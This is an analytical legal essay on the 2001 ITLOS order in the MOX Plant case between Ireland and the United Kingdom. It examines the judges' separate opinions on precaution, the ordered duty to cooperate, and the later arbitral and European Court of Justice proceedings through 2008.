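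### Székely's case for Ireland

Székely's main complaint in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Székely* was that ITLOS had given the United Kingdom the benefit of the doubt without any basis in law or science. He thought it had in effect accepted Britain's claims that the risk was "infinitesimally small", that commissioning was reversible and that the security risks were negligible. It had not explained why, although its Statute requires a judgment to give reasons. He argued that the judges faced uncertainty, since the British claims were unproven and Ireland's evidence had evidently not impressed them either, and that precaution should therefore have led them to suspend the plant.

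Székely's main evidence was the environmental statement of 1993, which he called "totally inadequate by any standard". It consisted of assertions by the company that wanted to build the plant, and no independent body had validated them. The British state owned the company, so government approval was not an independent check either. The statement contained no specific assessment of how discharges or shipping would affect the sea. Because the company admitted no potential impacts, neither the statement nor the authorisation included any measures to reduce them. Székely thought this failure alone justified suspension, since assessment is a central tool for preventing environmental harm.

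He also objected that ITLOS had judged the plant in isolation from the rest of Sellafield. Ireland had argued throughout that the new plant would intensify activities at a site with a poor record. Britain's own nuclear inspectors had investigated the falsified checks on MOX fuel and reported in February 2000 that the events could not have happened in a plant with "a proper safety culture". They traced one falsified record to 1996 and held management partly responsible. According to Ireland, BNFL did not appear to have met all the inspectors' recommendations when ministers approved the new plant.

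Székely overstated part of this when he wrote that the United Kingdom had produced no evidence for its claim about the risk. Goldsmith had shown the judges the Environment Agency's finding, and Britain also relied on the European Commission's opinion, neither of which came from BNFL. The rule on assessment is also less strict than Székely suggests. Article 206 of UNCLOS requires an assessment only where a state has reasonable grounds for believing that an activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea, and then only "as far as practicable". The United Kingdom later argued that it had never had such grounds, and that three assessments had met the requirement in any case. This is somewhat circular, because the government that wants the plant decides whether there is enough reason to study it. But a thin assessment does not automatically breach the article,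 let alone show that the plant is dangerous.

His complaint about isolation is strongest for accidents. For routine discharges, radiation protection authorities generally assume that harm rises in proportion to dose, so a small extra dose does the same harm in a polluted sea as in a clean one. On that assumption, the plutonium already in the sediment does not make the new plant's contribution worse. The assumption also means that no dose is entirely harmless, which gives some support to Ireland's objection to any discharge. The risk of an accident, however, depends on how a company runs its plants. The inspectors' criticisms concerned the same company making the same kind of fuel, and a forecast of doses from normal operation does not address them. Neither Britain's figure of a millionth nor the paragraph in which ITLOS refused suspension addresses the risk of accidents.

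Székely's criticism that the judges gave no reasons is fair, but a refusal based only on the short period does not imply that they believed everything Britain told them.

### Treves and the evidence for the right months

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, Treves regretted, like Székely, that ITLOS had not been more explicit, but he explained the result without taking either side on precaution. He thought the scientific arguments had not focused precisely enough on the months before the arbitrators could receive a request for measures of their own. The judges needed to know whether commissioning the plant could significantly increase radioactivity in the Irish Sea, or the risk of it, during those months. In his view, the evidence linking commissioning to such a risk was not substantial enough for them even to discuss whether it was conclusive.

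On this reading, precaution applies when there is serious evidence of a risk but nobody can yet prove cause and effect. It does not help an applicant that has no evidence on the relevant point, which here was the first few months of the plant's operation. If so, Ireland failed before precaution became relevant, and a better prepared applicant could still rely on it in another case.

Treves's reading is the most convincing of the three because it fits what ITLOS wrote and needs no general rule against weighing evidence. On this reading, Ireland should have estimated what the plant would release between December and the spring, both in normal running and in an accident during start-up. But BNFL held the information needed for that estimate, and Ireland had no commissioning plan or list of isotopes. Requiring a state to produce focused evidence about its neighbour's plant is fair only if the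 neighbour has to share the data.

Better data would probably not have changed the answer on routine discharges in this case. By 2003 the two governments had exchanged several rounds of pleadings and expert reports, and Ireland was still arguing mainly about principle. The gap in the evidence mattered more for accidents and security, where Ireland had little beyond the inspectors' report.

### Tuna, and "prudence and caution"

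Ireland had one precedent from ITLOS itself. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked it to stop Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. Although scientists disagreed about whether the stock was recovering, ITLOS told all three states to keep within the national catch limits they had last agreed and to count experimental catches towards them. It wrote that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to prevent serious harm to the stock. Ireland argued that those words applied even more strongly to radioactive discharges, which are irreversible.

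Wolfrum answered that the tuna case was quite different because all the parties there accepted that the stock was at its historically lowest levels. In the MOX Plant case, the judges would have had to decide for themselves whether any radioactivity from the plant would be harmful, and they could not assess the evidence about the state of the sea. He also pointed out that ITLOS had not mentioned the precautionary principle in its 1999 tuna order.

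The distinction is sound but limited. When everyone agrees that a fish stock is badly depleted, each additional catch adds to the problem, whereas a trace of plutonium in a polluted sea may or may not do measurable damage. The tuna order was also milder, since it held the three states to catch limits they had previously accepted. But the judges in 1999 did limit an activity whose effects the experts disputed. Ivan Shearer, the judge Australia and New Zealand had chosen for that case, thought the measures were rightly based on a precautionary approach even though the court had avoided the term. Székely quoted him and said the same was true of the measures in the MOX case.

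In paragraph 84 of the MOX order, ITLOS again used the phrase "prudence and caution", writing that they required the two governments to cooperate in exchanging information about the risks or effects of the plant and in devising ways to deal with them, "as appropriate". ITLOS had used the phrase in 1999 to support a limit on fishing, but here it used the phrase to support an order to cooperate, and the plant could start on time. The phrase does not appear in paragraph 89, which contains the binding measure.

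Treves wondered whether a precautionary approach suits rights of this kind, since precaution is usually about preventing damage, not about communication between states. He suggested that due diligence, the care a state must take over activities that might affect the environment, connects the two. A government that does not share information or listen to its neighbour may miss a risk that a careful government would have found. Cooperation can therefore be a precaution, and an applicant does not have to prove likely harm to justify it. It also demands far less of the host state than a halt would, so the case for it does not depend on settling who bears the burden of proof.

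Caminos and colleagues hoped that the consultations would lead to "a common understanding of the scientific evidence". Until they did, BNFL could run the plant, and Ireland would have to accept any remaining scientific uncertainty.

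## The duty to cooperate and the measure the Tribunal ordered

Ireland asked ITLOS for four measures. The Tribunal granted none of them and ordered one that neither government had requested. All 21 judges voted for that measure, including Anderson, who thought the Tribunal should have ordered nothing, and Székely, who wanted the plant suspended.

### A measure nobody had requested

The reasoning takes up three short paragraphs. In paragraph 82, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the duty to cooperate "a fundamental principle in the prevention of pollution of the marine environment" under both Part XII of UNCLOS, which deals with protecting the sea, and general international law. It added that the duty creates rights that it may find appropriate to preserve. In paragraph 83, it recalled that its Rules allow it to order measures different from those the applicant requests.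 In paragraph 84, it said that prudence and caution required the two governments to cooperate.

The right to cooperation that ITLOS chose to protect was already part of Ireland's case before the arbitrators, although Ireland had not asked ITLOS to order talks. Ireland wanted the arbitrators to find that Britain had failed to cooperate by refusing to share information and by authorising the plant while proceedings about access to information were still pending. It also wanted them to keep the plant closed until the two governments had jointly adopted a plan for responding to a terrorist attack.

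ITLOS adopted only a weaker form of Ireland's third request, that Britain do nothing to aggravate the dispute. It wrote in paragraph 85 that both governments "should" avoid aggravating or extending the dispute, but left this out of the binding measure in paragraph 89. Székely would have preferred paragraphs 82, 84 and 85 to be in the binding part. The fourth request, that Britain do nothing to prejudice the carrying out of a later award, has no counterpart in the order.

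The unanimous vote seems to have been partly a bargain. Székely wrote that he did not dissent because a dissent would have led the Tribunal to adopt the same measure on a basis he found unacceptable. That basis was the express finding against Ireland that Anderson wanted. The Tribunal left that finding out, which kept Székely's vote and probably explains why it gave so few reasons for refusing to suspend the plant.

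### "Should" and "shall" in the treaty

ITLOS called cooperation fundamental without citing a particular article. Ireland had relied mainly on two articles. One of them, Article 123, applies to enclosed and semi-enclosed seas, and nobody disputed that the Irish Sea is one. It says that the states around such a sea "should co-operate with each other" in exercising their rights and performing their duties. It adds that they "shall endeavour", directly or through a regional organisation, to coordinate in several areas, including the protection of the marine environment.

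In a treaty, "shall" normally creates an obligation and "should" a recommendation. Ireland's lawyers accepted this distinction in *Co-operation*, a chapter of its Memorial. They described the first sentence, which uses "should", as moral in its language, and the second, which uses "shall", as binding at once. But the second sentence bound a state only to try in good faith to coordinate, and they conceded that it might not oblige states to reach agreement on measures or policies in every case. A government would breach it by acting alone, with no attempt to coordinate and no regard to its neighbour's interests. Those interests had to be actual, not hypothetical, and a government can hardly know them without asking.

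Ireland also argued that the "should" sentence had some legal force, for three reasons:

1. Judges should read the treaty's binding duties, such as the duty to protect the marine environment, in the light of article 123 when they apply them to a semi-enclosed sea.
2. Good faith rules out a blanket refusal to cooperate. A state that gives up a declared policy on which its neighbour relies must also give notice.
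3. Article 300 forbids states to abuse their rights under the treaty, and article 123 helps to show what counts as abuse in a shared sea.

These arguments are sound but add little. The first and third only help to interpret some other duty. The second would apply to a government that refused all contact, but Britain could point to a long list of contacts.

Anderson thought the wording of article 123 was deliberately weak, because the drafters wanted the treaty to apply equally in all seas. They had allowed states to coordinate through organisations because some Mediterranean states did not recognise each other or have diplomatic relations. Such organisations existed around the Irish Sea, where the European Community managed fishing, Euratom (the European atomic energy community) and OSPAR helped to coordinate radiation monitoring, and an international council coordinated marine research.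 He therefore saw little to examine in Ireland's claims under article 123.

Article 197 applies to every sea and does use "shall", but it requires states to cooperate in drawing up international rules, standards and recommended practices. Ireland argued that it also implies duties to inform, consult and coordinate. A duty to help write common rules is quite different from a duty to consult a neighbour about one factory, and Anderson objected that the consultation ITLOS ordered went beyond both articles.

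He accepted, though, that the wider duty existed in general international law, and traced it to the United Nations Charter and the duties that neighbouring states owe each other. Wolfrum put it more strongly, calling the obligation to cooperate with states whose interests may be affected a *Grundnorm* (basic norm) of Part XII and of customary environmental law. He thought it marked a shift in the legal order because it balances a state's sovereignty with the interests of the community of states.

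Paragraph 82 fits this view better than it fits Ireland's reading of article 123, which belongs to Part IX of the treaty. In that paragraph, ITLOS referred only to Part XII and general international law. The duty it enforced therefore did not depend on whether the Irish Sea is semi-enclosed or on how a court interprets the word "should" in article 123.

Provisional measures preserve the rights of the parties, but UNCLOS mostly lays down obligations. Only Wolfrum discussed this difficulty. Between two states, one state's obligation is the other's right, but he wrote that in a treaty with many members it would be too simple to assume that each obligation gives every other member a right of its own. He concluded that Ireland at least had "a legally protected interest" in Britain's cooperation over the Irish Sea. Such an interest seems enough to support provisional measures for a neighbour on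 the opposite shore, but it would be harder to say the same of a distant state with only a general interest in clean seas.

### What the two governments had to do

The measure itself is a single sentence. The two states "shall cooperate" and must "enter into consultations forthwith" for three purposes:

1. to exchange further information about the possible consequences of commissioning the plant for the Irish Sea;
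2. to monitor the risks or effects of its operation for the Irish Sea;
3. to devise, as appropriate, measures to prevent pollution that might result from its operation.

The order to start talks at once bound Ireland as well as Britain. In October Ireland had refused to hold talks unless Britain was willing to suspend the plant's authorisation. After the order of 3 December, Ireland could no longer set that condition and had to negotiate over a plant that was about to open.

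Ireland gained the most from the first aim. Britain had to provide "further" information, so it could not simply refer to what it had already published. But the order contains no list of documents and no rule on what a government may withhold for reasons of security or commercial confidentiality, and such withholding had caused much of the trouble. The information also had to concern consequences for the sea. Sales volume might qualify, because it affects the number of voyages and the amount of effluent. The plant's expected profit would not qualify, even though Ireland was arguing about the economic case before the OSPAR arbitrators. The order also leaves out security, although even Anderson, who opposed the measure, thought the governments should discuss security precautions.

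The monitoring requirement was less demanding than it sounds. ITLOS created no joint body and gave Irish inspectors no access to Sellafield. Each state could go on sampling the sea, but the samples could hardly show the new plant's effect, because its liquid effluent was to mix with the rest of the site's before reaching an already contaminated sea. Someone would have had to measure the plant's own releases inside the site, before the effluents mixed. Only BNFL and the British regulators could do that, and the order left the two states to settle in consultations whether Ireland would see the results.

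The English and French texts have equal authority, but they word the third aim differently. The English uses "devise", while ITLOS's *Usine MOX* (2001), the French version, uses *adopter*, to adopt. A government can devise a filter without ever installing it, whereas adopting one suggests that it will put it to use. The difference matters less than it seems, because in both versions the measures are a purpose of the consultations, and both leave room for the states to conclude that none are needed.

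Neither government therefore had to agree to anything. Ireland got no veto over the plant, and Britain did not have to accept Ireland's proposals. The order provided for no independent expert to examine disputed facts. Britain also did not have to delay the plant, since "forthwith" applied only to the start of the talks. If the two governments talked seriously for two weeks and still disagreed, BNFL could put plutonium into the process on 20 December without breaching the order.

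A state that has to consult must still meet, answer questions and consider the answers it receives, and it cannot treat the result as settled beforehand. Székely warned that Britain would run "perilous risks" of liability if it went ahead in total disregard of its duty to cooperate. Ireland could then have argued before the arbitrators that Britain had breached a binding order, in addition to pursuing its original complaints.

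ITLOS also required each state to submit an initial report on compliance by 17 December, according to *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001), the press release it published the same day as the order. The Tribunal's president could request more reports after that. This gave the judges some supervision, but they attached no consequence to a bad report.

ITLOS assessed urgency over a two-month period, but the measure was to last longer. ITLOS ordered it "pending a decision by the Annex VII arbitral tribunal", so it did not lapse when that tribunal was formed. Britain had to keep consulting Ireland and monitoring while the plant ran, until the arbitrators decided otherwise.

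### Urgent talks about a plant that could open

Article 290 requires urgency for every measure, even a mild one. ITLOS found no urgency for the measures Ireland wanted, but prescribed a different one in the same order without explaining why it was urgent. Treves thought the judges had distinguished Ireland's substantive right not to suffer pollution, or the risk of it, from its procedural rights to cooperation and information. In his view, they found no urgency for the substantive right and "implicitly considered" that there was urgency for the procedural rights.

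This helps explain the order because the two kinds of right are at risk at different times. Any pollution from the plant would build up over years, but a right to be consulted about opening a plant is most valuable before it opens, and BNFL was going to open this one in 17 days. Ireland also needed no scientific evidence to show that Britain had failed to consult it. Treves added that the talks should clarify the real disagreements before the arbitrators met.

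Székely thought the order contradicted itself. He asked why the governments had to exchange information "forthwith" and report by 17 December, three days before the commissioning, if the commissioning was not urgent enough to justify suspension. The only purpose he could see was to give Ireland a last timely chance to put its views, and Britain a last chance to reconsider the date in light of them. He also found it striking that ITLOS ordered measures against pollution after accepting, as he saw it, that there would be none.

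The second complaint is easier to answer. ITLOS's refusal to order suspension covered only a short period, and the measure was to last longer, so the judges could doubt that there would be pollution before the spring and still want the governments to prepare for it later. Székely was probably right about what the judges intended with the dates. ITLOS's *Order in the Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003) required similar cooperation but gave the two states three months to report, so the judges seem to have chosen the two-week deadline in the MOX Plant case with 20 December in mind.

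Treves's explanation removes the contradiction, but it raises the harder question of why ITLOS did not delay the plant's opening. If Ireland's right to be consulted was urgent because the plant was about to open, the obvious way to protect it was to delay the opening until after the consultation. ITLOS could have ordered a pause of a few weeks under the same rule that allowed it to order the talks. It did not discuss this option, and Ireland had not proposed it. Ireland had asked for suspension until the arbitrators could rule.

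Despite the arguments against it, a short pause would have been more consistent with the right that ITLOS said it was protecting. A host state has little reason to change its plans if it consults after fixing an opening date. On the other side, even a short delay would have cost BNFL money and perhaps orders. A pause that ended with the talks would also have given Ireland a reason to prolong them, although a fixed end date would have prevented this. And the judges who believed that BNFL could reverse the start-up could reason that Britain would still be able to act on what it learned in January.

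Until the arbitrators were in place, article 290 of the treaty allowed ITLOS to modify its measures as well as prescribe them. If the reports of 17 December had shown that Britain was refusing to talk, Ireland could have asked for a stronger measure, though it would have had three days to get it.

### Whether an order was necessary

Mensah agreed that a court can protect rights to cooperation and consultation with provisional measures. He did not think these rights were in danger of irreparable prejudice, because the arbitrators could still make Britain complete any steps it had missed. He regretted that ITLOS had not dealt with this point.

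He is right about the arbitrators' powers, but consultation gives a government a chance to influence a decision while the other side can still easily change it. If the arbitrators ordered Britain to consult in 2003, the meetings would be about a plant that was already running. Late consultation could follow every step of the procedure without giving Ireland the influence it would have had in November 2001, so it would not be a full remedy, even if the arbitrators considered it an adequate one.

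The wording of the order also helps to answer Mensah, who took the stricter test of irreparable prejudice from older case law. In paragraph 64 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea asked whether "action prejudicial to the rights of either party" was likely, and it did not say that the prejudice had to be irreparable. The judges did not say that they were applying a lower threshold to procedural rights. A lower threshold would be reasonable for a measure that requires little more of the host state than meetings and paperwork, and the stricter test could be kept for a measure that closes a factory.

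Anderson objected that ITLOS had used a formal order for something that should have been left to ordinary diplomacy. He would only have encouraged the governments to talk. He also thought that existing arrangements, including those under Euratom, fully covered monitoring of the plant and measures against pollution.

He had a good point about monitoring, because an order that creates no new body and gives no new access to data adds little to what Euratom and OSPAR were already doing. His objection is much weaker on information. Ireland had not learned through the existing channels when the plant would start, and both governments had set conditions that kept them from discussing it. An invitation to negotiate would have left those conditions in place, while a binding order removed Ireland's and required Britain to account for its conduct within two weeks.

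In a joint declaration, Judge Caminos and six colleagues attributed the lack of cooperation to a long-standing dispute over other activities at Sellafield, which were not before the Tribunal. They could not settle that dispute, so they regarded an order to cooperate immediately as the most effective measure they could adopt.

Ordering the governments to cooperate was the "most effective" measure if their main problem was that they were not talking, and suspension might even have made Britain less willing to discuss anything. That description is doubtful if they had talked for years and still disagreed about whether any new discharge was acceptable, because more information would not resolve that disagreement. Ireland's demand for no additional radioactive pollution suggests that at least part of the dispute was of this second kind. The judges were nonetheless right that cooperation was the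 only remedy on which all of them could agree, and it did not require them to find that either government's science was wrong.

### The duty after 2001

ITLOS went further two years later, when Malaysia objected to Singapore's land reclamation in and around the Straits of Johor. As in MOX Plant, it ordered the two states to consult, but it also required them to set up a group of independent experts, who had a year to study the effects of the works and propose remedies. Singapore had promised to take no irreversible steps in building the stone wall around one contested area until the study was complete. ITLOS ordered it to keep that promise and to avoid works that might cause Malaysia irreparable prejudice.

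The Johor order provided a neutral source of facts and a limit on what the host state could do in the meantime, which were both missing in the MOX case. Singapore had made this easier by offering to share information and to negotiate. ITLOS also took a broader view of its own powers. The arbitration panel was due by 9 October 2003, one day after the order, and Singapore argued that measures were unnecessary for so short a time. ITLOS answered that article 290 did not confine its measures to the period before the panel existed. If it had reasoned this way in 2001, Ireland would have had a stronger argument about harm that might occur after February, but it would still have needed evidence of that harm.

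In 2024 ITLOS gave an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a legal question rather than a ruling in a dispute between states, on what UNCLOS requires of states on climate change. It held unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity are pollution of the marine environment. ITLOS's *Advisory Opinion* (2024) devotes 28 paragraphs to global and regional cooperation. According to Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment*, a summary by a legal advocacy organisation, the judges found specific obligations to cooperate in five articles of Part XII, including article 197. States must cooperate continuously, meaningfully and in good faith, directly or through international organisations.

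This gives the duty a firmer basis in the treaty than the single sentence of 2001 did. The word "continuously" also helps, since a government could not satisfy it with one round of meetings before a plant opens. But the opinion concerns emissions from every country, which no state can control alone, so common rules are the natural form of cooperation. In a dispute over one plant in one country, the host state can act without anyone else's help. A duty to work with its neighbour in good faith limits how the host state makes its decision but still leaves the decision to that state.

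## What the order achieved

The order did not delay the plant. BNFL started it on the planned date, and Ireland understood that plutonium commissioning began on 20 December 2001, 17 days after ITLOS made the order. The order could still change what the two governments told each other. The litigation went on until 2008, and no court decided whether Britain had broken the treaty.

### Before the plutonium went in

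On 5 December, two days after the order, Ireland invited British officials to Dublin and sent them 55 questions about the plant and its implications for the Irish Sea. Ireland had asked many of these questions before without getting an answer. It also warned that opening the plant before the two states had cooperated as ordered could aggravate the dispute. Britain accepted the invitation on 7 December but wrote that many of the questions fell outside the dispute. It proposed that policy and technical experts begin exchanging information and that the governments review how well their existing coordination and monitoring arrangements worked.

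The officials met at Dublin Castle on 11 December. The Irish officials pressed for answers but got none that day, and by Ireland's account the meeting showed that the two governments interpreted the order differently. Ireland's minutes record one useful statement, by the British official Richard Wood, that any further reprocessing contracts would need government approval.

Both governments reported to ITLOS on 17 December, as the order required, and Britain answered 16 of the 55 questions the same day. Two days later the Health and Safety Executive, the British nuclear safety regulator, authorised BNFL to introduce plutonium. Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the minister, Peter Hain, replied that day to a member, Llew Smith, about the order's legal implications and quoted the duty to consult "forthwith". Ireland received the other 39 answers in two batches,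 on 1 February and 21 March 2002.

Britain complied with the wording of the order. It met Ireland eight days after the ruling, reported on time and eventually replied to the whole list. But about 70 per cent of the answers arrived when the plant already contained plutonium. Ireland argued in its Memorial that consultations about a planned activity "have no use" unless they take place in advance. That is too strong, because information about a working plant still helps a neighbour prepare for accidents.

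The governments also disagreed about the quality of the answers. The United Kingdom said it had withheld only confidential information, in particular where national security was at stake. Ireland formally reserved its position on whether the answers were adequate. Ireland had asked about the protection of ships carrying nuclear material, which an international convention requires escorts to keep under constant surveillance. The British answer did not mention escorts. When Ireland asked again, Britain replied that all its transports complied fully with the convention, and gave no details.

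### Ships that were hard to check

Britain's promises about shipping, on which seven of the ITLOS judges had relied, caused more trouble than the questions. Britain had promised that THORP would import no spent fuel before October 2002 under contracts for conversion at the MOX plant. In February 2002 Ireland learned, though not from the British government, that a German power station at Neckarwestheim planned to send five loads of spent fuel to Sellafield that year.

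Ireland thought these shipments might break the promise. It understood a new German law to mean that plutonium recovered in Britain could return to Germany only as MOX fuel. Ireland asked Britain either to confirm that the German material would not become MOX fuel or to delay the shipments. Britain did neither, and replied that it did not make public detailed information about the timing of nuclear transports. Ireland objected to being treated as part of the "wider public".

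Ireland's argument was an inference from German law and does not prove a breach. The promise depended on the terms of the contracts, which Ireland could not see. Anyone can see a ship enter the Irish Sea, but not what its owner intends to do with the cargo. The assurance was therefore much harder to check than it had seemed in Hamburg.

A second dispute concerned the MOX fuel with falsified quality records, which BNFL had to bring back from Japan. At the hearing, Britain's counsel had said that the fuel would go to a storage pool, not the MOX plant, and that he did not expect it until late 2002. In April 2002 Britain confirmed that it would arrive before October. Ireland then found American documents from September 2001, according to which the transfer would take place between April and December and the recovered plutonium would return to Japan in new MOX fuel. On 1 July the Environment Agency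 decided that the returning fuel did not count as waste, because it was to be used to make MOX fuel.

Britain could defend each statement separately. Its counsel had given the date as an expectation, the fuel would go into storage on arrival, and it was coming back because of the falsified records, not because the new plant had opened. The promises that ITLOS recorded did not mention the fuel. Still, Britain had told the judges where the fuel would go first but not what BNFL might do with it afterwards, which was more important. Ireland had to learn that from another government's files.

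By then Ireland was trying to extend the shipping promises, which were due to expire in October, long before any award was likely. In June and July 2002 it asked Britain to keep them in force until the arbitrators gave their award, and said it would prefer an agreement to a formal application.

The governments also failed to agree on how to share confidential information. In May 2002 Britain offered to tell Ireland the estimated number of MOX shipments a year if Ireland would keep the figure confidential. Ireland replied that it was neither a customer nor a competitor of BNFL, and that it could not accept that information was confidential before seeing it. It also refused to show Britain parts of its pleadings in advance, but offered to put the sensitive material in a separate document. A meeting on 25 June did not settle the question.

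The litigation made this harder to settle. Ireland wanted the shipping figures both to plan for emergencies and to use in its case, so Britain could not treat the request as only a matter of emergency planning. The litigation also limited discussion in the British-Irish Council, a forum for the governments of the two islands. Ireland and the Isle of Man had prepared a paper on Sellafield for its February 2002 meeting, but British officials were advised not to comment on the paper's substance because it raised much the same issues as the arbitration.

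Both sides caused delays. Britain gave Ireland a draft agreement on early notification of nuclear accidents in November 1999, and Ireland sent comments three years later. In June 2002 Ireland told the British coastguard that it could not yet finalise an agreement on rescue and pollution response. That September its radiation protection institute asked to extend a routine 1980 information agreement to nuclear submarines, then declined to sign the updated text without them. By January 2003 Ireland had still not accepted Britain's offer of a general review. In December 2001 it had good reason to want answers before a review, but it had much less reason to leave the offer open for more than a year.

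Meanwhile the ordinary contacts continued, most of which had begun before the order. British and Irish members of parliament visited the MOX plant together in January 2002. The heads of the two safety bodies met every year, and Britain had an informal arrangement to notify Ireland automatically of radiological incidents at its nuclear sites.

### What the arbitrators decided in June 2003

Five arbitrators, with Mensah presiding, heard the case in The Hague from 10 to 21 June 2003. Mensah had written a separate opinion in Hamburg. The panel's decision is in *Order N° 3* (2003) of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which served as its registry. According to the order, the panel was constituted in February 2002, two months before the governments notified ITLOS. Ireland could have asked the arbitrators for stronger measures from that February, and they pointed out that it had not.

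The arbitrators did not decide whether Britain had breached UNCLOS. The European Community had joined the treaty alongside its member states, so some of the rights Ireland relied on might have been matters for the Community. If so, only the European Court of Justice could rule on a dispute between two member states about those rights. The European Commission had said in May 2003 that it was considering legal action, and the arbitrators learned of this five days before the hearing.

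Neither government argued that the European court had exclusive power over the whole of UNCLOS, but both accepted that the arbitrators would have no jurisdiction if it did. The arbitrators could not be certain that the European court would reject that view, and they did not want two final and conflicting rulings on one issue. They suspended the case until 1 December 2003 at the latest, while remaining in charge of it. They rejected Britain's argument that the OSPAR Convention largely covered the dispute, so the suspension rested on the European objection.

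Because the suspension would lengthen the wait for a ruling, they invited requests for provisional measures. Ireland submitted one on 16 June with three main parts:

1. **Discharges.** The MOX plant would release no liquid waste into the Irish Sea. Its releases into the air, and THORP's releases into the air and sea, would stay at or below 2002 levels.
2. **Cooperation.** Britain would give Ireland monthly discharge figures for each plant, details of accidents, safety reports, reappraisals of the terrorist threat and daily news of approaching ships, all in confidence. It would also consult Ireland on any new reprocessing or MOX manufacture beyond existing contracts.
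3. **Assessment.** Britain would take no step that might prevent full effect being given to an environmental assessment, if the arbitrators later ordered one.

Ireland no longer expressly asked for the plant to close. But in Britain's view, some of the measures Ireland requested would in effect have shut it for at least several months, so the request still raised the question ITLOS had faced in 2001.

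Unlike ITLOS, which could look only at the short period before the panel existed, the arbitrators could consider any harm likely before their final decision, which now looked further off than expected. They also had far more evidence. They still refused the measures on discharges, because they did not think Ireland had shown that the plant would do serious harm to the sea in that time. Ireland's Attorney General had accepted that the plant's discharges were "not of a significant magnitude".

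Ireland's own Memorial estimated that the MOX plant would release about half a gigabecquerel a year of plutonium other than plutonium-241 in liquid waste. The corresponding estimate for THORP was 700 gigabecquerels, so Ireland's serious pollution claim concerned THORP. Ireland estimated that discharges would rise by about 170 terabecquerels (170,000 gigabecquerels), not counting tritium, if the MOX plant helped BNFL win contracts for another 7,000 tonnes of spent fuel. The arbitrators found no clear sign of this, because Britain had stated on 13 June that there were no proposals for new reprocessing contracts.

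Ireland lost the same point again before the arbitrators, with a longer window and better evidence, so the two-month window that had been enough to defeat its request in Hamburg had not hidden a strong case. ITLOS had left open who must prove that the circumstances justify provisional measures. The arbitrators placed that burden on the requesting state, at least for their own case, and did not discuss the precautionary principle. For measures to protect Ireland's rights, they required urgency and irreparable harm, a stricter test than the wording ITLOS had used.

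The arbitrators also refused Ireland's requested measure on assessment, partly because it was so vague that Britain could not have known what it had to do. On cooperation, they made no new order but did not dismiss Ireland's complaint. They found that cooperation had increased since December 2001, as the order required, and noted that Ireland acknowledged some improvement. But they were concerned that cooperation "may not always have been as timely or effective as it could have been". They did not decide which government was right about particular documents.

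The arbitrators traced some of the problems to the lack of secure arrangements between the governments for coordinating the many agencies involved. They recommended that the two states set up such arrangements and carry out the general review, which Britain had first offered 18 months earlier. Recommendations do not bind states, but the arbitrators also confirmed the ITLOS measure, which was binding, and required reports on both by 12 September. They also recorded a British statement that Ireland would be invited to take part in consultations before any decision to authorise further reprocessing at THORP.

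On 16 October, Ireland's environment minister, Martin Cullen, told the Irish parliament that the arbitrators had suspended the hearings until the two states resolved the questions of Community competence "with the European Commission", or until 1 December at the latest, according to the parliament's official record (Oireachtas, 2003). He also said that they had affirmed the provisional measures from Hamburg.

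Both points are broadly accurate, but the order is less favourable to Ireland than this wording suggests. The arbitrators wrote that the European institutions, particularly the Court of Justice, would have to decide the question, whatever Ireland and Britain agreed. Talks with the Commission could not settle it with certainty. The arbitrators also affirmed the Hamburg measure, which Ireland had already held since 2001, but rejected outright its new requests on discharges and assessment. Cullen was speaking one day after the Commission had authorised proceedings against Ireland.

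### Two defeats in other courts

Ireland lost its separate case about the withheld economic reports on 2 July 2003, eight days after Order No. 3, when a majority of the arbitrators under the OSPAR Convention ruled against it. The convention gives a right to information about the state of the sea and about activities that affect it or are likely to. The majority found that Ireland had not shown that the missing passages were information of that kind. Britain said they consisted mainly of potential customers' names and contract details such as prices and volumes.

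This result is defensible under the treaty's definition of environmental information, but it shows how narrow a right to such information can be. Britain could withhold the tonnage BNFL expected to sell because the figure concerned the company's business rather than the environment.

On 21 October 2003 Ireland asked the UNCLOS arbitrators to wait for the European Court's judgment, and they agreed in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 4* (2003). The two states had to keep reporting on their cooperation every six months, and the British statement about consultation over THORP stayed on record.

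In *Commission v Ireland* (case C-459/03), decided on 30 May 2006, the Court of Justice held that the parts of UNCLOS on which Ireland relied belonged to the Community's legal order, and that Ireland had breached European law by taking the dispute to outside arbitrators. It also held that Ireland had breached a duty to inform and consult the Community institutions first, and no other judgment in the affair found a state in breach of a duty to consult.

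The judgment meant that Ireland could not get an answer from the arbitrators on whether Britain had assessed the plant properly and cooperated enough. It did not find that Britain had done either. ITLOS's reading of article 282, which had kept the UNCLOS procedures open to Ireland, still made sense, but it could not release Ireland from its obligations as a member of the European Community.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 5* (2007) lists joint reports by the Irish and British governments in November 2003 and then every May and November until May 2006. It also cites a November 2006 letter in which Britain wrote that cooperation on nuclear energy and radiation protection had continued to improve, "with beneficial outcomes". Ireland then asked whether the reports were still appropriate. The arbitrators suspended the duty to report in January 2007, Ireland withdrew its claim the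 next month, and the arbitrators formally ended the case in June 2008 with their Order No. 6.

The arbitrators never replaced the ITLOS measure, so an order made to cover a gap of about two months remained in place for six and a half years. A suspension order on the same terms could have kept the plant closed for about as long, though the arbitrators' findings in June 2003 suggest they would have lifted it.

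### What the two governments agreed

The most practical results came while the case was suspended. In late 2004 the two governments announced arrangements on Sellafield. Ireland's radiation protection institute gained access to the site, and so did the Irish police, who wanted to understand its security. Ireland also obtained access to data from Britain's network of radiation monitors, and the governments formalized the notification of nuclear incidents.

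These arrangements dealt with several of Ireland's old complaints. The Irish government now had formal channels for news of an accident, and its experts could visit the site. The arrangements did not give Ireland a say over what BNFL made or discharged, or reduce the discharges.

The order helped to produce the agreements between Britain and Ireland, but nobody can say exactly how much. Britain had drafted the notification agreement two years before the case began, so the idea did not come from the tribunal in Hamburg. But Ireland sent its comments on that draft only in November 2002, when cooperation had become an issue before the arbitrators. From 2003 both governments had to report to the arbitrators every six months on what they had done. A regular deadline gives officials a reason to finish a draft that would otherwise wait.

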